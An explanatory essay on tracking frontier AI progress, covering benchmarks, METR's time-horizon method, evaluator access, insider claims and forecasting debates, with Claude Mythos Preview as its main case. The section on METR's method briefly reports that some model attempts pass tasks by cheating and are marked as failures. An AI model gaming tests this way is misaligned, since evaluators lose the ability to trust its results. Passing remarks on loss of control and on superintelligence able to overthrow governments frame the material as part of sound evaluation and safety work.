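# How to track frontier AI progress, and what to do with what you learn

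## What is being measured, and who measures it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, including those their developers have not released. Since about 2022, a small field has grown up to measure how fast these models are improving. Its members test the models, estimate how much computing power went into training them, ask engineers how much faster they work with AI, and track what AI companies spend and earn. Forecasters use the results, and some AI companies have promised to take particular safety measures when a measurement passes a stated level. But the people who measure progress have access to very different amounts of evidence, and the things they measure do not always rise or fall together.

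Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model from the American company Anthropic, shows both difficulties. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic employees had been using an early version since 24 February, and signs of its strength had appeared earlier, during training. For at least six weeks, anyone who ranked the world's best models from public information was probably leaving out one of them.

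### From computing power to test scores

A language model begins as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains how training sets them. During pretraining, the network predicts pieces of text, and a program grades the predictions and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve later ones. This process repeats over trillions of pieces of data. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training program strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones.

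Training compute is the computation used to train a model. Research compute is the computation a company uses for experiments to find out which new ideas to include in its next big training run. Epoch AI (2026), a research nonprofit, gives both uses as reasons for tracking data centre construction. A new data centre looks much the same from outside whichever use it will serve.

Training compute for AI models has grown more than fourfold a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. This kind of improvement is called a compute multiplier. Multiplying the two rates gives a roughly twelvefold yearly rise in what researchers call effective compute. This number is useful but slightly circular as a measure of inputs to AI, because the threefold part comes from comparing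 models of equal performance, and performance is an output.

The usual measure of what an AI system can do is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly cannot, even after searching Google for half an hour. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did barely better than guessing. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 70%, about the same as the PhDs.

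A benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score near the top, a point known as saturation. This can happen quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, 48 of them private. In January 2026 Epoch AI, which built the test, reported that models had collectively solved 17 of the private problems. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had saturated the test by September.

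Many newer tests are tests of AI agents. An agent is a model running inside a program, called the scaffolding, that lets it open files, run code, look at the results and go on to the next step. An agent's score depends on the model, the scaffolding, the computation allowed for each answer, and any safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a successor to Mythos Preview, reports scores for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Fable, the version for general release, has safeguards that block or limit some work in risky areas. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. That gap is trivial, but it could be much larger in cybersecurity or biology. A model also exists in more than one version before release. Anthropic took snapshots of Mythos Preview at several points in training and used a variant without safeguards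 for some of its tests, so "the model" may refer to any of these.

### Four things that people call progress

"AI progress" can mean growth in inputs (compute, money and researchers), in what models can do, in how much AI speeds up AI research, or in AI's effects on the wider world. How much progress Mythos Preview represents depends on which of these is measured.

The public knows little about the inputs to the model because Anthropic does not disclose compute and training information. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading explanation for the model's strength is a significantly larger pretraining run. The jump in capability was clear, however. Anthropic found gains above its own earlier trend, and the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

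The company attributed Mythos Preview's gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, and judged that the model fell short of its threshold for automated research, which is two years of progress compressed into one. It said it was less confident in this view than it had been for any earlier model. AI may still have begun to speed up its own development, but benchmark scores alone could not have shown this, since a bigger training run can produce the same jump in capability.

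Effects on the world lagged behind because Anthropic decided against general release, largely on account of the model's hacking skills, and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Revenue is one rough gauge of such effects. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of that article. Todd points out that revenue also pays for more compute, so some of the output becomes input. The four quantities are connected, but with delays that nobody knows precisely, so a rise in one is weak evidence about the present level of the next.

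### Who does the measuring

METR (pronounced "meter", for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It developed the time-horizon measure, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Donors, including foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, fund its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does accept a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

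Epoch AI works mostly from public information. According to its *For press*, it was founded in 2022 to help the public understand AI "from a neutral perspective". It keeps databases of models, chips and benchmark results, follows data centres through satellite images and building permits, and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its largest funder by far is the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, which gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and government bodies have also paid it for work, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a benchmark Epoch AI then used to compare OpenAI's models with their rivals. Epoch AI discloses all this, and it set aside 20 of FrontierMath's Tier 4 questions as a private holdout.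 The arrangement is still worth keeping in mind when a company advertises its FrontierMath score.

Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Both test models under agreements with the companies, sometimes before release, and the public sees only some of what they find.

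Forecasting groups mostly use other people's measurements. For example, Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which is best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, told Epoch AI that the group had used the capabilities index to work out the recent rate of software progress, an input to its forecasting model. So a forecast may agree with an index because it was partly based on that index.

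The companies themselves publish system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and gives its test results and safety findings. In a risk report, a company covers its models together and argues that the danger from them is acceptable, and it may rely on evidence that readers cannot check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public material, including internal test suites and a staff survey.

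A developer can even write two versions of the same report. Anthropic shared a private version of its August report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its wording with the public version's. In public, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but "not yet" twofold. In private, it put its central estimate slightly under two and called it plausible that the overall speed-up was already greater than that. The two statements are compatible, but they would leave most readers with different impressions.

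### Outsiders, evaluators and employees

What a person can know about a frontier model depends mainly on where that person stands. An outsider has public data. An evaluator with privileged access sees some of what the company sees, under conditions. An employee works with the model every day. For Mythos Preview, the information moved outward roughly like this:

| When | What happened | Who could know |
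|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February 2026 | Training showed early signs of very strong general abilities; Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before wide internal use | Employees |
| 24 February | Internal use of an early version began | Employees |
| 16 February to 16 March | METR assessed the best internal models of four companies, Anthropic among them | Employees and a few evaluators |
| Before 7 April | Outside groups, including government organisations, tested Mythos Preview | Employees and those testers |
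| 7 April | Anthropic published the system card and opened access to selected partners | Anyone could read about the model; partners could use it |
| Later in 2026 | Anthropic released Fable models, with safeguards | Anyone could test a restricted version |

The main advantage of outside measurement is that other people can repeat the work. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a public model, or dispute the choice of models in a chart. Outsiders can also spot a large data centre in permits and satellite images well before any company trains a model in it, but they usually learn about capabilities late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), argues that this lag changes what outsiders conclude as well as when. From public models alone, one could defend the view that Mythos was a single step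 up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but Mowshowitz finds that view untenable once the chart includes Anthropic's later internal models.

The weakest form of privileged access is testing a finished model shortly before release. METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used AI and how fast it was improving. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which has six people according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's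 own.

Outside evaluators who see more of a company's data are not always free to publish more. In the early 2026 pilot, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and could redact whatever it chose. METR acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies affected its reporting. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that the company had made these redactions. Readers of such an assessment get a conclusion from people who saw the data, but have to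 take much of the reasoning on trust.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a rule that, even inside METR, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and that they discuss it by codename.

Nobody has settled how this kind of access should work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. It also conceded that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its financial interests differ from those of a nonprofit funded by donations.

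Employees see the most, and see it first, but their accounts are not neutral. Many own shares in their company, confidentiality limits what they can say, and impressions of one's own productivity are a poor substitute for measurement. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. No outsider could have run that survey, and Anthropic itself thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

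Anyone who wants to act on such numbers first has to choose a measure, because the case of Mythos Preview looks different depending on whether the question is about capability or research speed. The next step is to check which version of the model was tested, in what scaffolding, who scored it, and what was left out. Only then can one test whether a jump like the one in April 2026 was a single unusual result or a trend break, meaning a lasting change in slope. The forecast depends on the answer, since the same few data points lead to very different dates depending on the slope one draws through them. The decision comes last, and it may have to be made while the companies still hold most of the evidence.

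## Reasons to watch closely, and reasons for doubt

The case for following AI progress directly, rather than waiting for the news, rests on four premises: exponential growth looks minor until late, preparing for a large change takes longer than the warning period, insiders see results first, and the speed of AI progress has often surprised even well-informed people. An outsider who believes all four should watch the trends even if the companies hold most of the evidence, because by the time a change is obvious in ordinary life, it may be too late to prepare.

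The case for watching closely doesn't require a predicted date for AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that can do anything people can do). But most people who make the case have a date in mind, so it helps to consider their reasons and their date separately.

### "A few hundred people"

The best-known case for watching closely is *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment fund. Aschenbrenner thought that only a few hundred people, mainly at AI companies and elsewhere around San Francisco, could see what was about to happen. He wrote that these people had been derided as crazy, but had predicted the advances of the previous few years by trusting the trend lines.

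The essays extrapolate those trends. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and the efficiency of algorithms were each improving about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold combined, which is close to the twelvefold figure from 80,000 Hours. He added "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent. He argued that AI had gone from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a smart high-schooler with GPT-4 in four years, so another jump of that size was likely by 2027. The comparison with children is the weakest step in the argument, because a preschooler can go on to learn almost anything and GPT-2 could not.

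*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded the main predictions. Its author relied on Claude for much of the research and drafting and took responsibility for the grades.

| Aschenbrenner's prediction | Standing in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace many college graduates by 2025/26 | On track: GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on GDPval, a test of realistic job tasks |
| Compute and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track, with individual models scattered around the trend |
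| Spending accelerates towards trillion-dollar clusters | Ahead of his projections |
| Open models fade and secret methods give the US a lasting lead | Wrong: the best open models were three to six months behind |
| Models can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027/28 | Open, with no such project so far |
| Superintelligence follows, with a decisive military advantage | Too early to grade |

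The deadlines for the open predictions have not passed. Aschenbrenner also warned that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders have no good way to check whether the breakthroughs leaked.

Aschenbrenner's predictions were most accurate where he could extend an existing trend. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 check of his predictions, notes that he expected models to master GPQA Diamond within "the next generation or two", when Claude 3 Opus scored 60%. It took about 18 months. He also named electricity, rather than chips, as the main constraint before most of the industry did. His one clear miss was about what governments and rival developers would do, where he had no comparable trend to extend.

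The claim about a few hundred people is harder to defend than the forecasts. Aschenbrenner said he had used public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. So the advantage he described came largely from taking public trends seriously, which someone outside San Francisco could also have done. The claim also treats disagreement as ignorance, which is a bad habit for a forecaster.

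### Growth that looks small until late

A quantity that doubles ten times grows about a thousandfold. After five doublings it is only about 3% of its final size, and an observer could easily conclude that little is happening. *Exponentially counterintuitive*, an essay that draws on the Covid-19 pandemic, argues that people who fail to imagine such growth may also avoid remembering that they failed. It recommends writing predictions down and comparing them with what happens.

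Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made the same comparison with Covid in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025). He complained that people decided progress had stopped because they saw a chatbot make mistakes or noticed little difference between two releases. He predicted instead that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

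Both of Schrittwieser's predictions have done well on the tests he was using. The best models can now complete software tasks that take people eight hours or more, as *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains. On GDPval, models beat the human baseline soon after the test came out. But these scores meant less than many readers would have assumed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses GDPval as its example of why benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will take over a job.

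The obvious objection is that exponential growth ends. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives the example of NASA, which started in 1958 with 0.1% of the US federal budget. Its funding rose tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four. Anyone extrapolating from that growth would have expected a moon base, but NASA's share of the budget halved within five years and never recovered. Carlini saw a similar risk for language models, because much of their progress came from spending more on each training run, and investors could lose patience.

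Carlini nevertheless thought that nobody had found a limit. Physics explains why a taller tower will never reach the moon, but no such law applies to language models, and people who announced a limit kept having to move it. In 2021 Carlini had been sure that a model trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. By 2025 the last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge, and it lasted about eighteen months. Mukunda (2026) recounts in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI's models solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in September 2026. Mukunda still objects to projecting the trend forward, because learning more gets harder the more one knows. This is a good reason to expect progress to slow at some point, but not a way to predict when.

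Tracking AI would still be worthwhile if progress stalled. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) argues that plateaus are dangerous because people pay less attention while the ingredients of the next jump accumulate. Chips keep getting cheaper, so whoever finds the next working method can immediately use far more computation. Meanwhile, people connect AI to more of their work, so a new model spreads faster and its early faults do more harm. And if advocates have promised steady progress, a pause makes people less likely to believe their later warnings. Leicht therefore recommends making fewer confident extrapolations, which many trend-watchers would dislike.

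Something like this happened on a small scale in 2025, when many people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 and took a more sceptical view of AI. Two of the leading proponents of that view, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, were unimpressed by their new supporters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they asked how good someone's evidence was to begin with if one product could change their mind about the whole trajectory of AI.

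### Whether preparation takes too long

*AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that three US government bodies and eight large technology companies responded to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity in the week before 3 December 2026. The companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Organisations that didn't know where they used the old encryption had to find out before they could start. Mowshowitz concludes that AI will keep gaining abilities that nobody had listed, which is a problem for anyone who plans to prepare only once a specific danger appears.

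In the worst case, there could be very little warning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Few institutions can do much in a year, but it would be a mistake to plan only for that case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

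In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as "normal" in their sense. They expected AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations, professions and laws change slowly whatever a model can do in the laboratory. If they are right, most people will get plenty of warning, and tracking adoption is more useful than tracking capability.

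Their position has since become more specific. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, maintains that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement. He also thinks no milestone inside a company will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They announce a new organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement to get early warning. These leading sceptics of fast change now disagree with people like Mowshowitz mainly about what follows from a capability, and much less about whether to measure it.

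Their argument is strong for jobs and economic growth. If AI proposes a new drug, someone still has to run clinical trials that take years, and a person who tracks only benchmark scores will miss this. The argument is much weaker for hazards that need very few users. An attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganise, and Mythos Preview already had its hacking skills on the day Anthropic announced it. Diffusion can also be fast inside AI companies, where the users are the developers.

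### How far to trust insiders

Insiders see results early and talk about some of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from engineers writing code on laptops to agents that write whole files, and warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic led some forecasters to move their dates earlier. Mowshowitz told them they should have made many of these updates months ago, and asked why they had needed METR's assessment to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace.

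The obvious objection is that the people making these statements profit when others get excited. Employees own shares, executives have to raise money, and Aschenbrenner's fund invests based on the view he popularised. Insiders have also offered dates that look too early. In late 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that eyeballing the rate of improvement suggested AGI by 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected events to clearly disprove Anthropic's prediction by mid-2027. The researcher still expected AI to roughly double the speed of research engineering by early that year, so the disagreement was over the size and timing of AI's progress.

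But a company that has promised to take costly precautions at some level of capability has a financial reason to understate its progress, just as it has one to overstate it to investors. Anthropic's public risk report in August was more reassuring about the speed-up of its research than the private version. Readers therefore can't correct for a company's motives by discounting all its claims by the same amount. Sceptics have motives as well. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

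Even an honest engineer with no shares could generalise too far from the work they see up close, if that work is unusually easy to automate. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, wondered why so many top researchers expect AI to be better than them at their jobs within a few years. He thinks it is because they are watching a huge acceleration in infrastructure and engineering. He agrees that models will become superhuman in those areas, but doubts that this will make the models themselves very different in nature.

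Mowshowitz's complaint is therefore fair to people who had ignored the companies altogether. It is less fair to people who gave the companies' statements partial weight, then changed their minds when outside evaluators with access to internal data supported those statements, since outside evaluations are meant to inform such judgments.

### Fast progress on a long road

AI has surprised experts such as Carlini. From about 2018 to 2021 he regarded language models as toys with no practical use, even after several models that others considered groundbreaking. The two-year scorecard estimates that the typical date experts predict for AGI moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years, although the surveys behind such figures define AGI in different ways. Experts have also overestimated progress. In the 1970s, Carlini recalls, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human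 intelligence within three to eight years.

Carlini concluded that people should have very wide error bars. In March 2025 he said he would not be surprised if, within three to five years, models could do most economically useful thinking better than human experts. He also would not be surprised if, after five years, they were only better and cheaper in ordinary ways. He expected something in between. He advised anyone who believed in a fundamental limit to name it in advance, and to admit the mistake if a model crossed it. He disclosed that he would be joining Anthropic a week later.

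But the surprises may all have come from the same sort of task. Steve Newman pointed out in *AI is Racing Forward* (2024) that people test AI on what is easy to test, such as passing the bar exam, and leave out most of practising law. Nobody was asking a model to run a class of eight-year-olds or sort out a struggling team. Newman imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, but it has never faced an opponent or worked with teammates. He also compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is moving fast but has a long way to go.

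This is still the best objection to reading a benchmark chart as a countdown. The newsletter Understanding AI similarly argues that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas in real workplaces the goals may shift halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether the job went well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes much of this, saying that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

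Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI does not have to make all its progress by the same route, because it could start designing better AI, as if Newman's speedboat designed faster boats. AI research has many checkable measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. If models become very good at improving those measures, the resulting methods should help with other tasks too, just as techniques first developed for school mathematics did.

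The disagreement then comes down to whether AI research is that checkable. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models. A series of acceptances would weaken Newman's argument more than high scores on verifiable tasks would, so both sides have reason to follow the repeats.

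### Whether watching makes the race worse

Close tracking might also speed up AI progress. Moore's law began as an observation about how many components fit on a chip, and chipmakers turned it into a target. A company or government that sees a rival pulling ahead on a public chart has a similar reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner moved from trend lines to rivalry within a few paragraphs. He wrote that America would be in "an all-out race with the CCP" if it was lucky, and in a war if it was unlucky.

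But the trend lines alone were not enough to support that step. It also assumed that a country could keep its methods secret and so hold a lasting lead, a prediction the scorecard marks as wrong. If anyone can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, tight security only delays rivals from getting the capability. A commenter on the scorecard replied that a few months may be enough to sustain an arms race. Even so, people who had tracked open models as carefully as computing clusters would have had less reason to endorse Aschenbrenner's version of the race.

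People who want to slow down need measurements too. Christiano's call to pause work on better frontier algorithms depends on an estimate of how close the danger is, and any agreement between rivals would need a way to check compliance. Publishing what a model can do helps competitors less than publishing how its developer achieved it, which is roughly the distinction Anthropic drew when it redacted METR's assessment. Capability results can still cause alarm, and better results may cause more. The risk of speeding up a race is a good reason to publish methods sparingly, but not a good reason for governments and the public to know less than the companies do.

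### How much attention is enough

Two forecasters discussed these questions in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation and gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a runaway improvement in AI research within three years. They agreed that a serious plan is needed even on Erdil's numbers, and that antagonising China is unwise if safety may eventually require a treaty.

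So preparing makes sense under a wide range of forecasts, at least for sudden hazards such as cyberattacks. Insiders do have a head start, whatever one thinks of their judgement. The other two premises support less than their advocates often want. Exponential growth is easy to underestimate while it lasts, but that doesn't show it will continue. Past surprises are a reason for wide error bars in both directions, not for choosing 2027 in particular.

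This justifies close and regular attention from employees of frontier AI companies. With their head start, they may be able to correct a misleading public statement or raise a concern while there is still time to act. They should be most suspicious of their own impressions in the kind of work that AI automates best. Writing down in advance what they expect the next model to do, and what would change their minds, takes about an hour.

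Policymakers need continuous coverage, but no one person has to read every model release. Leicht recommends giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to monitor the field themselves, since that capacity is useful whether progress booms or plateaus. The same staff should also follow adoption and its bottlenecks, because a minister who hears only about capabilities will act too early on jobs and may act too late on security.

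An ordinary professional can follow AI much less closely. A few hours every few months is probably enough to try current models on real tasks from one's own job, including those the models failed at last time. Narayanan warns against a popular response in Silicon Valley, which is to make as much money as possible before human skills lose their value. If AI turns out to amplify people's work, those who do this will have missed an unusually good time to build skills that complement it. Kokotajlo would give different odds of that outcome, but a nurse or an accountant gains little from checking the odds every week.

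## Measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete

Much of the argument about how fast AI is improving centers on one chart, often called "the METR graph". It plots AI models by release date and time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who wrote in 2025 that many people first came across the argument for AI's importance through this benchmark. Time horizons are easier to grasp than GPQA Diamond scores because everybody knows what an afternoon's work is, but they are also easy to misread.

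### From tasks to a trend line

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task must be self-contained, have a result that a program can check, and be a single piece of work. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system is a better example of a long task, because each fix may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

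Next, METR pays skilled contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates the time instead.

The AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, inside scaffolding that METR has adjusted on a separate set of tasks. Each attempt passes or fails. Staff look for attempts that passed by cheating and mark them as failures. The next step, which METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions sets out in detail, is to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. With base-2 logarithms, the curve is:

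p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, p is the model's chance of success, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than a four-hour task, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and p is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. On a 16-hour task, which is two doublings longer, the same model succeeds about 23% of the time. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon 2.3 doublings below four hours, or about 48 minutes. If β were 1.2, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 48 minutes, but the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

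Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried a linear trend and a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at some date, but the exponential trend fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better.

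Small differences in doubling time soon lead to large differences in forecasts. If a 12-hour horizon doubles every seven months, it will be about 40 hours a year later. If it doubles every 129 days, close to the pace METR has measured since 2023, it will be about 85 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, it will be more than 200 hours.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. Models usually finish much faster than people do. Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is also too low for many kinds of work. METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limitations says that some tasks are worth automating only at success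 rates of 98% or more. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon, because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no broken ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

### How the estimates have changed

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since revised its tasks and calculations, but many people still remember the original figure.

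In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, but still considers them an improvement. A reader who saw only the old and new doubling times could easily have mistaken the change in tasks for a speedup in AI progress.

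In March METR corrected an error in its calculation. An unnecessary term had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models by up to about a fifth. The corrected 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, was 11 hours 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

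The first four rows below give the January figures, which METR calculated before it corrected the mistake.

| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Caveat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9 minutes) | 5.4 minutes on the original tasks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour (32 minutes–1 hour 46 minutes) | 56 minutes on the original tasks |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes (1 hour 57 minutes–8 hours) | 2 hours 18 minutes on the original tasks |
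| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes (2 hours 50 minutes–12 hours 9 minutes) | 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes (5.3–66 hours) | Corrected in March 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 16 hours or more | At the limit of what the tasks can measure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours (5–40 hours) | Counts cheating as failure; METR doesn't consider it robust |
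| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | New tasks, mostly with estimated human times |

The last row comes from an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. Some news reports now give four months as the doubling time on METR's first chart, so anyone quoting a doubling time should say which period and tasks it covers.

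### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None took more than 30 hours. These tasks were enough when the best models failed at almost everything above an hour or two. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Once a model passes most of the hardest tasks, few failures remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 16 months of progress at the post-2023 pace.

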